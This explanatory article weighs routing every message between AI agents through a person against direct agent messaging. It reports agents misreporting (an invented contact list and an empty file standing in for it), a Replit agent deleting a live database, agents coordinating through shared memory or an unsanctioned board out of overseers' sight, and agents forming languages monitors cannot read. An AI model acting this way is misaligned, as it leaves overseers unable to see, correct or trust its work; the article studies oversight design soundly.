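# Routing Messages Between AI Agents Through a Human: Oversight Gains, Error Catching and Costs

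## What it means to route every message through a person

In a system with a human router, every message between AI agents must pass through a person, who can read, block, change or delay it. The alternative is to let the agents message each other directly. People who build and supervise teams of agents disagree about which design gives better oversight.

### Agents and their messages

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define AI agents as systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) defines an agent more mechanically, as a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) that runs in a loop towards a goal and has access to tools. The loop separates an agent from a chatbot. The model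 produces a command, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back into the model's input for the next step. A coding agent can write a program, run the tests, read the error message and try again many times before a person looks at anything.

One reason to split work among several agents is speed. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, give the example of financial analysis, where separate agents can study a company's revenue, costs and market at the same time. But on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, every team they tested did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. Another reason to split work is that models have different strengths. In *I built agmsg so Claude Code and Codex could stop using me*, the developer fujibee describes a hard problem on which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept going in circles. Codex, OpenAI's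 coding agent, produced a correct version from the same specification almost at once. Since then fujibee has used Claude Code for daily work and Codex for reviews and hard cases.

Teams of this kind are still uncommon. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports an April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals in which 69% used a single agent in their current work, 17% used several specialised agents and 16% used several overlapping or coordinated ones.

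Agents that share a job send each other instructions, findings, files and requests. Each transfer of work or information is a handoff, and many are short. In a sample message from Anthropic's product documentation page *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, one agent tells another that a database change has finished: "The new column is tenant_id, and rebasing on main is safe now." This means the recipient can now update its own copy of the code. The recipient gets only that text and the sender's name, not the sender's files or earlier conversation.

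Other messages are much longer, and their form matters to anyone who has to read them. *What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) compares five common choices: forwarding everything an agent wrote, including its reasoning; having the agent write more briefly; forwarding only its conclusion; forwarding a short summary; and forwarding only the work product, such as a plan or a critique. None was best in every case. The messages that helped the next agent most set out what the sender had done, the evidence for it and the result. The study aimed to help agents, but a human reader is in a similar position. A person can read a bare conclusion in seconds but has nothing to check it against, while a full transcript provides plenty to check but may take longer to read than the work justifies.

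### One message, step by step

Suppose a small firm wants a program that downloads exchange rates every night. A research agent finds out how the data provider's service works, a coding agent writes the program, and a reviewing agent looks for mistakes. The research agent writes a message to tell the coding agent that the service allows 100 requests a minute.

With a human router, that message goes into a person's queue. The coding agent waits or works on something that does not depend on the answer. The person reads the message and has to judge whether it is true, whether the coding agent needs it, and whether it asks for anything the coding agent should not do. The person checks the provider's documentation and finds that the limit is 100 requests an hour. The person can then correct the figure and forward the message, send it back to the research agent with a question, or drop it.

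If the person forwards the message uncorrected, the coding agent builds the program around the wrong limit. The reviewing agent may miss the mistake, because the code will look right if the specification it receives contains the same figure. This is a propagated error, a mistake by one agent that another agent accepts and builds on. A checker's catch rate is the share of incoming errors that the checker notices and stops.

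The finished code then goes through the same person to the reviewing agent, and the review comes back the same way. Even if nothing goes wrong, the person has to route three messages for this small job, and two more for each further round of revision.

Chat models have a place in their input for what the user writes and usually none for what another agent writes, so text that a person forwards arrives as if that person had written it. Unless the person labels it, one agent's guess has the same standing as a human instruction. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a study of agents working in pairs, tells each agent in advance that the user will act as an intermediary, and labels everything that comes from the other agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's messaging feature similarly tells the receiving agent that a message came from another session (another running copy of Claude Code), and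 such a message never counts as the user's consent.

### Neighbouring arrangements

Three other roles are easy to confuse with the human router. They differ in what each one sees and what each one can stop.

| Role | Sees | Can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Human router | Every message between agents, before delivery | Any message |
| Orchestrator (an AI agent that hands out work and combines the results) | Every message that passes through it | Any message that passes through it, but no person need be aware of it |
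| Approval gate (a point where an agent must wait for a person's consent before a particular action) | The proposed action | That action, but none of the messages that led to it |
| Person who reads logs | The trace, meaning the record of the agents' steps and messages, after the fact | Nothing that has already happened |

Real systems mix these. *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026) describes an astronomy project with an orchestrator and an approval gate. The orchestrator proposed each milestone, the researchers approved or changed it, and the orchestrator then assigned the work to specialist agents. In a typical exchange, a critic agent then challenged a claim and an editor agent revised the text. The researchers approved the milestones without having to read each objection before the editor agent received it.

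Anthropic's Claude Code has separate checks for messages and actions, which show the difference between a human router and an approval gate. In some circumstances, the software holds an incoming message and opens a dialog with the sender's name and a preview. The person acts as a human router who can approve or deny the message but not edit it. By default, the software drops the message if the person doesn't respond within five minutes. If the agent receives the message and needs permission to act on it, a separate prompt appears as an approval gate. Forwarding "the old table is no longer in use" therefore doesn't authorize the agent to delete the table. Even a person who approves the deletion may not know that the reason for it was another agent's mistake.

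A person who reads the logs afterward often has the fullest view. *Beads Gave My Agents Memory. Thrum Gave Them a Voice*, by a developer who built a messaging tool for coding agents, describes going back through the entire history of messages, status updates and handoffs once the work was done. A person who routes the messages may see less, since a message can leave out the steps behind it, but sees each one in time to intervene.

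### Counting the channels

In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, agents exchange messages only through one central hub, which can be a person or a program. In a mesh, agents message each other directly.

A full mesh of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, because each agent is linked to *n* − 1 others and each link joins two agents. A hub has *n* links, one to each agent. With three agents, both have three links. With ten agents, the mesh has 45 links and the hub has 10, and with twenty, the mesh has 190 and the hub has 20. Adding an eleventh agent to a group of ten adds ten links to the mesh and one to the hub.

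Routing every message through one person makes oversight easier because there are fewer channels to watch and they all meet at one point. But having fewer channels does not reduce the number of messages. If ten agents each send six messages an hour to one other agent, each agent in a mesh receives six an hour on average. A person acting as the hub has to handle all sixty, or one a minute with no breaks.

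The hub's other supposed advantage is that it limits the spread of mistakes. Researchers measure this as error amplification, which is how much more often errors appear in a team of agents than in a single agent doing the same task. Kim and Liu found less error amplification in teams with an orchestrator than in teams whose members worked without communicating.

### No second channel

A human router controls only what agents send as messages. If one agent can write to a file that another agent reads, the two have a second channel that the router doesn't see. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual places where this happens: shared documents, code repositories (which hold a project's files and their history), notes on shared work, and task queues. The design must therefore ensure that no file, memory or tool the agents share carries information from one to another. A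 reference library that agents can read but not change would be acceptable, provided that reading it leaves no trace the others can see.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this matters well beyond cases in which agents are trying to get round the person. In the experiment, each of four agents received a short arithmetic task and a store for notes. The instructions presented the store as a convenience for the agent's own work and didn't mention other agents. Two of the four held halves of one problem. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 659838 and the second the digits of 861298, and both had to report the product of the two sums, though neither had the other's number. Each saved its own sum (39 and 34), listed the contents of the store again, found an entry under the name of the number it was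 missing, read it, and submitted the correct answer, 1326.

When the agents shared a store, both got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. In a second version, which another researcher built independently, the figure was 47 of 50. When each agent had a private store and everything else stayed the same, both figures fell to zero. With one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, agents read each other's entries in all 50 runs when they had a routine instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, but in only one run without it. The agents sent no messages in this experiment, so a person assigned to read every message would have had nothing to read.

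Something similar has happened outside a controlled experiment. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

Abrahamsson and colleagues advise developers to treat shared state as a communication channel by separating it, giving each agent its own named area, and keeping a log. Strict human routing works only with full separation, because a log lets the person see what the agents shared only afterwards. Each agent then needs its own copy of the project, and the person has to pass files as well as messages between agents. This is a heavy demand in software work, where the shared repository is what the agents are building.

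### Routers by accident and by choice

Many people already route messages between agents without intending to supervise them, often because they use coding agents from different vendors and have no convenient way to connect them. In agentchute's *You are the message bus* (2026), the developers ran Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini side by side. When one agent found a possible flaw in a specification and suggested asking another about the wording, a person copied a summary into the other window, waited, and copied the reply back. fujibee did this dozens of times a day and occasionally pasted the wrong thing. When an agent got stuck, a developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) had it write everything into a file, then personally put the question to another model.

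A message can also pass through two people. *The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) describes an engineer whose assistant writes an installation guide. The engineer pastes it into a chat, and a colleague gives it to her own assistant, which finds that the guide leaves out the required software versions. A question about the missing versions then goes back through both engineers. People other than programmers also move information between systems. *The Hidden Cost of Disconnected AI* (Brenner) reports a survey by the business-software company Workday in which many office workers spent hours each week doing this with data.

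Most of these developers disliked relaying messages, and several built tools to get rid of the task. Their experience shows that the arrangement is possible with a handful of agents. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because their aim was to deliver the messages, which a person can do without checking them. The agents in the agentchute account also shared a repository, which gave them a second channel.

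A few tools deliberately keep a person in the path. *downbeat* is a free program that carries messages between coding-agent sessions on one machine, and its documentation calls it a "human-in-the-loop message bus". The user registers each session as a parent or a child. When a message reaches a parent, the program notifies the user, and the parent acts on it only if asked. If the user turns on monitoring for a child, the child checks its inbox every three minutes by default, carries out any tasks it finds and sends back the results. The user consents to this once and does not review each task. The program therefore routes messages to a parent through a person, but gives that person less control over messages to the children. Because the sessions run on one machine, they may also be able to communicate through shared files unless the user prevents it.

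Anthropic's Claude Code has a stricter but narrower option. Users can require their own approval before any message goes to a session on another machine, even when they have switched off ordinary permission prompts. The option does not cover messages between sessions on the same machine.

All of these designs depend on the person actually reading the messages. Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore warnings that are too frequent or too complex, and that they may trust automated systems without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias. A person who rubber-stamps messages, approving them routinely without examining them, still delays every message but stops hardly any errors.

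People who take oversight of agent teams seriously hold roughly three positions. Some want to require a person to relay every message, because they think no agent should build on another's output until a person has read it. Others would let agents message each other directly and have people set goals and make decisions, because they consider relaying text a poor use of a supervisor's time. Still others would have software check and record all the traffic between agents and call in a person only at chosen points. This resembles what Chan and colleagues call an oversight layer, which combines a monitor that detects when someone should intervene with a way for them to do so.

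## The case for a mandatory human router

No one seems to have published a defense of requiring a person to relay every message. The reasons for such a rule do have defenders, mostly security writers, researchers and officials who want something milder. Together, these reasons make a better case than the rule's lack of supporters suggests, although each depends on conditions that many systems won't meet.

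### One person sees all the traffic

When a team of agents produces a result, the explanation is spread across each agent's instructions, its working and the messages it received. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report funded by the Australian government, that a supervisor can struggle to work out why the team acted as it did even when all of this is recorded and legible. A human router has less to reconstruct because they followed the exchange as it happened. If the research agent in the exchange-rate example reports a limit of 100 requests a minute, and two days later the reviewing agent mentions 100 an hour, the router sees both figures even if neither agent does.

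This holds only if the agents have no second channel, such as a shared repository, and one person can keep the whole exchange in mind. That is plausible with three agents but much less so with twenty. If the organisation hires a second router to share the load, no one sees everything any more.

### A mistake can stop at the first handoff

Agents are often poor at catching errors passed to them by other agents. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a three-agent chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. Adding another AI checker is of limited help because models tend to make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues also cite a study of more than 350 models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same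 wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Reid and colleagues also describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of the agents were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name instead of reporting that the list was missing. Every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list was real, and the four each spent more than eight hours over four days looking for the contents.

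People told the agents throughout that the list did not exist, but the search continued until someone stepped in to end it. This is only one incident, and newer models have since replaced the ones involved, but it illustrates well why checking a message before delivery might be more useful than correcting the error afterwards. A router who stopped o3's request would have had only one confused agent to deal with. Once the file existed, the belief spread through the file system without any messages for a router to stop.

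The argument depends on the router noticing the mistake, and it's unclear how often people do. It also depends on the router's judgement being independent of the agents'. A router who asks a chatbot whether each message looks right reintroduces the blind spots the agents share. If Barrak's result is typical, much of the benefit would come from checking the first plan, which doesn't require anyone to read the rest of the messages.

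### The person knows things the agents do not

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studies how people find errors in the work of agents that operate a computer. It lists what users contribute besides fixing errors: knowledge of their own circumstances and preferences, their expertise, and the ability to adapt when requirements change or something unexpected happens.

When routing messages, a human's most useful knowledge is probably of who may ask for what and who may know what. An agent without permission to delete customer records can ask an agent that has permission, which may treat the request as a legitimate order. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. Agents are also poor at tracking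 whose information is whose. In tests their report cites, models summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, even with explicit privacy instructions. A sales manager passing such a summary to a supplier's agent would usually know to remove the customer's prices.

The router needs the knowledge to judge the agents' messages, though, and in a large organisation nobody may have it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes a system at the accounting firm PwC in which three agents draft sections of internal reports. PwC divides responsibility for the system among the project owner, a technology risk team, the developers, and the specialists who review the drafts. None of these people could judge every message the agents might send. IMDA also warns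 that people who use agents to write software may lack the expertise to review it. A junior employee assigned to forward messages may be less able to judge most of them than the agents are.

### Messages have to stay readable

Agents write to each other in ordinary language mainly because their models learned from human text. Reid and colleagues consider this partly luck and warn that training for efficiency could erode it.

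Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes experiments on how agents might develop their own languages. In one scenario, a stranger beside a sick alien has to describe the symptoms to a doctor by phone, and the patient gets worse if they take too long. Two agents that repeat a task like this have a strong incentive to shorten their messages. In another experiment, a spot-the-difference game, agents under pressure did develop their own language. The researchers worry that people would then be unable to monitor the agents, trace how they reached a result, or take over from one of them.

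A human router deals with this directly, since a message that the person can't read doesn't go through. But the person has to refuse obscure messages as well as coded ones. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) describes an experiment by Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York, in which agents living in a simulated town used the phrase "The ledger remembers" more than five thousand times. To them it meant that the town kept a record of everyone's conduct and that reputations built up over time. A router seeing the phrase for the first time could read every word but would not know what the agents meant by it.

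Developers also have to avoid rewarding agents for getting messages past the reader. Reid and colleagues warn that monitoring can pressure agents to use secret codes when an overseer's constraints conflict with the agents' objectives. They recommend keeping the results of any legibility check out of the agents' training.

A more basic objection is that even a clear message can leave out much of what the agent is doing, though a partial view may still be much better than none. Reid and colleagues make a similar point about the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. It doesn't always match what the model goes on to do, yet reading it remains one of the best ways to spot trouble, and for some tasks the model can't succeed without writing certain things down. Messages are somewhat similar. If the coding agent needs the request limit to do its job, the research agent has to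 send it, and the router sees it. The danger is that a router who reads a clear message may feel better informed than they are.

### Somebody answers for each handoff

If a team of agents pays the wrong supplier, someone has to answer for it, and nobody can discipline a language model. The cause may also be hard to find. Reid and colleagues describe three ways the search can fail: the record has gaps, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify, or there is no decisive step because many individually reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. With a human router, a named person signs for every handoff, which gives that person more reason to read each message. The sign-offs also close gaps in the record of messages and make the decisive step easier to find. Where many reasonable actions combined to cause harm, the router at least had a chance to see it building.

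This works only if the person has time to read the messages and the authority to refuse them. Otherwise the organisation has someone to blame but no better supervision than before. Accountability is also a weaker reason for routing than it first appears, because an organisation can make someone responsible for a system, or for particular approvals, without having them relay messages. Reid and colleagues recommend roughly this approach.

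### The work cannot outrun the reader

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that effective oversight is difficult when agents interact with one another at superhuman speed and scale. Emergency stops and rollbacks may come too late, and some actions cannot be reversed. Agents carry on when a person reading their logs falls behind, but they have to wait for a human who routes their messages. Reid and colleagues argue that any system whose reviewers have more work than they can handle should slow down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers. Mandatory routing slows the system down automatically.

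Managers then have to tolerate a growing queue instead of pressing the router to clear it. That takes some resolve, since *Regulating AI Agents* also notes that such oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents. The agents must also be unable to do much damage between messages, because a router slows their conversation but not the work each agent does alone. Reid and colleagues mention a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live production database, and a rule about messages between agents does not prevent an action that an agent takes by itself.

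### Who comes near the position

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, gave a well-known version of the worry about language in the Noema interview *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*. He described a future in which agents work together on problems, develop their own language and do things that people don't understand. "That's the limit, in my view," he said. But he proposed unplugging the computer at that point, not putting a person between the agents. Fortune (2024) reported a similar remark, that systems able to improve themselves need "somebody with the hand on the plug".

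Schmidt's other views make him an unlikely supporter of the human router. In the Noema interview, he expected new models to be checked by "AI checking AI", because human monitoring alone is too hard. *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* (Fore, 2026) reports that he now thinks AI could eliminate thousands of jobs held by "glue people", who coordinate the work of others. Relaying messages between agents is a clear example of such work. Schmidt co-founded the philanthropy behind the language experiments, and its researchers are trying to understand how agents' languages develop, which is very different from proposing that people relay the messages.

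The security writer Roger Grimes (2026) comes closer in *AI-to-AI Communication and Secret AI Code Must Be Stopped At All Costs*. He wants to force AI systems always to communicate in a form people can understand, and accepts the loss of efficiency. He also wants people involved in all critical tasks and decisions, and able to review what the agents send each other. He doesn't require a person to relay the messages, though, and for organisations that can't prevent AI-only communication he settles for whatever audit trails they can get. Grimes writes for KnowBe4, which sells security training and a suite of AI defence agents, which it advertises after the article. The company therefore stands to gain from readers' alarm about AI, though this doesn't make the argument for readable records wrong.

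Others who take the risks of interacting agents seriously propose different measures. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which works on this problem. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, they compare agents to merchant ships and call for the equivalent of ship tracking: registries, a unique identity for each system, central reporting of incidents and safe protocols. *A2H* (2026) proposes a protocol that lists a person as a contact for agents, sets conditions for when agents should contact that person, and turns agents' output into short, readable messages. This makes the person easy to reach, but the agent starts the exchange and most messages between agents never reach a human.

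### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for employment, education and law enforcement as well as AI in certain regulated products. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

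The Act then requires that overseers be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, legislators postponed them through an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which the EU published on 24 July 2026.

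Article 14 won't require anyone to route every message through a person, even once it applies. Many agent teams, including the one in the exchange-rate example, would probably fall outside the high-risk category. For those inside it, the article covers the system's operation and output but doesn't mention messages between the system's parts. It requires that people be able to step in, not that they approve each step. Legislators explicitly required people to confirm each item where they wanted that. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, for instance by face, two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions to this rule are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

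A company could use a human router to help it comply. It would also need a way to halt the agent, because withholding an agent's messages doesn't do that. And it would have to take the automation-bias clause seriously, since a person who approves one plausible message after another is clearly at risk of that bias.

The Commission's scientific and ethics advisers have since made a similar but more demanding request. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) summarises their joint statement of November 2026 as calling for "meaningful human oversight", with stronger safeguards where a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

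### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA last updated it in June. The framework, which is guidance for organisations, comes close to rejecting the strict rule because IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "impractical at scale". It instead recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, which include high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour such as an agent opening a database outside its scope of work, and limits that users set, for instance on the size of a purchase.

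The strictest of the four arrangements IMDA describes has a person review and approve every action an agent takes. For messages between agents, IMDA instead suggests software measures, namely limits on shared memory and structured formats that let through fewer unintended instructions than free text. Reid and colleagues, whose report is not Australian government policy, also think it may be unnecessary to send every request to a person. They would attach a short, readable summary to each handoff, stating the objective, sender, recipient and task. This would keep much of the readability that a human router is meant to provide, without a person having to relay each message.

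IMDA shares the worry about rubber-stamping and advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take. A very low rejection rate or very quick answers may be a warning sign. Anyone running a human router could use the same two measures.

Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, chose its checkpoints by scoring each type of internal IT request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review at each step was realistic. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. Dayos doesn't let the agent handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and the release of new software into live use. This is stricter than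 having a person read the agent's messages.

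## The case for letting agents talk to each other directly

Most people who want agents to message each other directly still want someone to supervise them, but they don't want the supervisor to spend the day copying text. In *More AI agents can mean more work for humans*, Goomanovsky separates judgement from clerical coordination, arguing that a person should approve a risky action, settle an ambiguity or step in when the agents misbehave, but shouldn't have to carry context from one agent to another. Goomanovsky runs BAND, a vendor in this market, and has an interest in the conclusion. The distinction is still useful, because relaying messages takes time away from the decisions that need a person.

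### Asking the agent that has the answer

Suppose the coding agent in the exchange-rate example doubts the figure of 100 requests a minute. With a direct channel, it can ask the research agent where the number came from, and the research agent can look again. If a human routes the messages, both the question and the answer join the human's queue. If every question has to wait, developers will be tempted to tell their agents to ask fewer.

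In *Claude Relay*, the developer vildanbina describes keeping one Claude Code session open for a project's server code and another for its web pages. When the second session needed the structure the first had used for a user's data, vildanbina switched windows, asked the first session, copied the answer and switched back. The first session already had the answer, and vildanbina writes, "I was the slow part of the loop".

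Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, compare direct communication between agents to a factory, where someone who needs a new product's specifications asks the research department and not the head of their own division. Their AI example is Anthropic's Claude Research feature, in which a lead agent sends other agents to search for information. The searching agents write their results to a common file system, so the lead doesn't have to take in everything they produce, and each specialist decides how to present its own findings. A human router or lead agent who summarises a message has to guess which details the recipient will need.

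Schneier and Sanders also report that, according to Anthropic, running the agents in parallel improved research speed by 90%. This is better evidence for using several agents than for letting them talk to each other, because Claude Research has a lead agent and its agents mostly run isolated searches. Direct messages should help most when agents need information or work from each other partway through a task, but Anthropic found that its agent teams were poorly suited to work with many dependencies between agents. A mesh may therefore work best when agents do largely separate jobs and occasionally need to ask each other a question.

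### What developers say about relaying by hand

Several developers have described what went wrong when they carried messages between agents themselves. Their accounts are anecdotal, since none of them counted errors before and after they stopped. Most were also promoting a replacement.

People who relay messages between agents often complain that it breaks their concentration. fujibee found that relaying between Claude Code and Codex broke focus and occasionally led to pasting mistakes. AgentDM's *I got mass-DM'd by my teammate's Claude Code* describes a programmer with six files open who had to stop to ask Claude Code a colleague's question, and then three follow-ups. After the two installed AgentDM's messaging service, their agents settled a similar question in about eight seconds, and the programmer learned of the exchange only later, from a dashboard. AgentDM presents this as a success,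 and it may have been one, but nobody checked the answer before the colleague's agent used it.

Losing the reasons behind earlier decisions matters more for oversight, because it causes new errors. On Product Hunt's *agmsg* page, a user who moves work between Claude Code and another coding tool, Cursor, says a worse problem than the copying is that the second agent "loses the why" and confidently rewrites things the first one got right. *Cross-Agent Context Transfer* (2026) describes the same failure, in which the receiving agent can't see why the code looks as it does and proposes changes that undo deliberate decisions.

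Direct messaging doesn't solve this by itself. fujibee told the Product Hunt user that a messaging tool carries only what the sender writes, so the sender should be instructed to begin with what it did and why. A human router can impose the same rule. In *Inviting two AI agents to generate a collaboration protocol*, a developer relayed notices between a drafting agent and an editing agent working on a set of slides. Each proposed edit was a short file containing the current text, the new text and the reason, and the editing agent did not act on a proposal until the developer approved it. The project accumulated 67 proposals, and the history linked each applied change to its reason. Even so, the developer advised that once the routine works, the human should stop carrying messages and only approve or reject changes.

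A direct channel lets the recipient ask what the sender meant. In a Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's messaging feature, one commenter warned that agents' handoff documents often state assumptions with great confidence and mislead the next agent. Two-way messages had worked much better for this commenter because they were tied more closely to the work the agents were coordinating.

In *my design record ruled out agent to agent messaging* (2026), a developer describes trying direct messages and not keeping them. The original design had ruled them out, stating that "Artifacts survive; messages need a listener." Six days later, the developer built a step on them anyway. The messages went unread, and the work arrived both times through shared files.

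### What they built instead

fujibee's replacement is agmsg, a free program that lets coding agents from different companies message each other on one machine. The first version used plain text files, which became corrupted when two agents wrote at once, so fujibee moved the messages into a small database. Sending a message adds a row. On the receiving side, according to GitHub's *agmsg* page, a watcher can pass the new row to the agent in about five seconds.

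The program doesn't stop two agents from asking each other for clarification indefinitely, and it can't prevent them from taking the same task, so the user has to manage these problems. fujibee limits the number of turns and tells the agents to stop and contact a person if they aren't making progress.

Xavier built Handoff, a relay for AI agents, out of a similar annoyance. *I built a relay so my AI agents stop talking through me* describes how Xavier copied Claude's output into the chat program Slack, and a colleague pasted it into his own Claude and sent back a screenshot of the reply. Handoff gives the agents named channels, and each agent has permission to read or write only in certain ones. Xavier tested it on a simulated software release with seven agents, where the agent that built the software could post in the build channel but only read the deployment channel. Handoff blocked every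 attempt to write without permission during the test.

These permissions take over part of a human router's job. Goomanovsky concedes that without them, removing the person from a handoff also removes whoever was enforcing the boundaries. But a channel permission controls only who can post and who can read. It doesn't check whether a message is true, or whether an agent that is allowed to post has included a customer's prices.

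### Claude Code agent teams

Claude Code offers both a hub and a mesh, so it is convenient for comparing them. In the hub version, the main agent acts as an orchestrator and starts helpers called subagents. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that each subagent works in its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and returns only a summary. This version is no longer a pure hub, because subagents can now message each other if the main agent gave them names.

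Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a mesh design called an agent team, which is experimental and off by default. One session, the lead, starts several teammates, each a full session. A teammate receives the project's standing instructions and an opening prompt from the lead, but not the lead's earlier conversation. Any teammate can message any other by name. The software writes the message to the recipient's mailbox, a file on the user's machine, and delivers it automatically. Teammates usually also share a task list, from which each can claim the next task that doesn't depend on an unfinished one. When a teammate finishes, the software notifies the lead and includes the teammate's final answer.

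If the exchange-rate job ran this way, the coding agent would ask the research agent about the limit directly, and the reviewing agent would send its objections straight to the coding agent. The lead would receive their final answers but wouldn't have to relay their earlier messages.

The user sees a list of the teammates below the prompt and can open any teammate's transcript, write to it, interrupt it or stop it. Another display gives each teammate its own pane. The user can therefore read a great deal, but messages are delivered whether or not the user has read them. A related feature, which MacRumors' *Claude Code Adds Cross-Session Messaging on macOS* (2026) reported in August, sends messages between sessions that the user started separately. Claude Code at first displayed each of these incoming messages in full. By default, it now shows only the sender and the first line, and the user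 has to press a key to read the rest.

Claude Code replaces the router's judgement with rules. Messages between teammates follow the same labelling and consent rules as messages between separate sessions. A teammate that was refused permission for an action can't bypass the refusal by asking another teammate to do it. Permission requests appear in the lead's session, where the user answers them.

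Plans are an exception. A teammate that starts while the lead is in planning mode can't change anything until it submits a plan for approval, but the software approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead or the user reading it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the normal permission checks.

In auto mode, software also reviews each message between agents before delivery and can block it. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) announced that auto mode was becoming the default. A team in this mode is a mesh in the sense that any agent can address any other, but their messages must pass this review.

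Anthropic recommends starting with three to five teammates and warns that a team costs considerably more to run than a single session. It advises against using teams for sequential tasks, which fits Kim and Liu's results on planning, and for edits to the same file, where teammates can overwrite each other's work.

### What Agent2Agent standardises

Claude Code's mailboxes work only between copies of Claude Code, but the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets agents from different makers communicate. Google created A2A, and the Linux Foundation (2025) took it over in June 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, says more than 150 organisations support it.

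An A2A agent publishes a "card", a file at a fixed web address that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it a message and follow the resulting task through standard states such as submitted, working and completed. It can also list and cancel tasks with standard commands. The firm's research agent could use this to ask the exchange-rate provider's agent about the request limit, without either company knowing how the other had built its system.

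The standard doesn't settle the argument about oversight. None of these commands requires a person to read a message, but an organisation can still route messages through someone. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is designed to let agents work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. This protects each company's secrets, but it also means that a full record of the messages may not explain why either agent acted as it did.

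### Agents that check each other's work

A human router is one checker with limited time. Agents that message each other directly can check each other's claims against the code, test results and logs, including claims that a busy person would let through. The developers of agentchute, a messaging tool for agents, say this happened while they were writing its specification. Claude asked for an independent review, and Codex looked for places where details of one program had slipped into the general rules. Codex sent its findings as messages, and Claude made the corrections.

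Anthropic suggests a more combative version for debugging. If an app keeps closing after one message, five teammates can each investigate a different explanation and try to disprove the others. Anthropic expects the surviving explanation to be much more likely to be correct. This is plausible because an agent working alone tends to stop at the first explanation that fits, but it is the maker's expectation, not a test result.

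Agreement among agents can also mislead. innerloopai's *i killed my agent team* describes a virtual development team with sixteen agent definitions, which ran well for most of a year and then stopped being any good. Because the agents all agreed, the team seemed at the time to be running more smoothly than ever. fujibee prefers reviewers from a different company because "different models fail differently", but Reid and colleagues cite research in which two wrong models often gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that this helps less than one would hope. An agent adds much more evidence by running the program and reporting a failed test than by reading another agent's message and agreeing with it.

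### A record read too late

Supporters of direct messaging also argue that it makes the record easier to review. When people relay messages by hand, the history ends up scattered across terminal windows, chat threads and screenshots. agmsg keeps every message in one file, which anyone with access can read after the agents have stopped.

Other tools keep less. agentchute's developers say it has no durable audit log. Claude Code deletes a team's directory, including its mailboxes, when the session ends, but keeps the task list and session transcripts for a period the user can set. Even agmsg's history is, in fujibee's words on Product Hunt, "not a structured audit of actions", because it doesn't connect the messages to the files each agent changed. An organisation that lets agents talk freely because it can review them later has to make sure its tools keep the records it would need.

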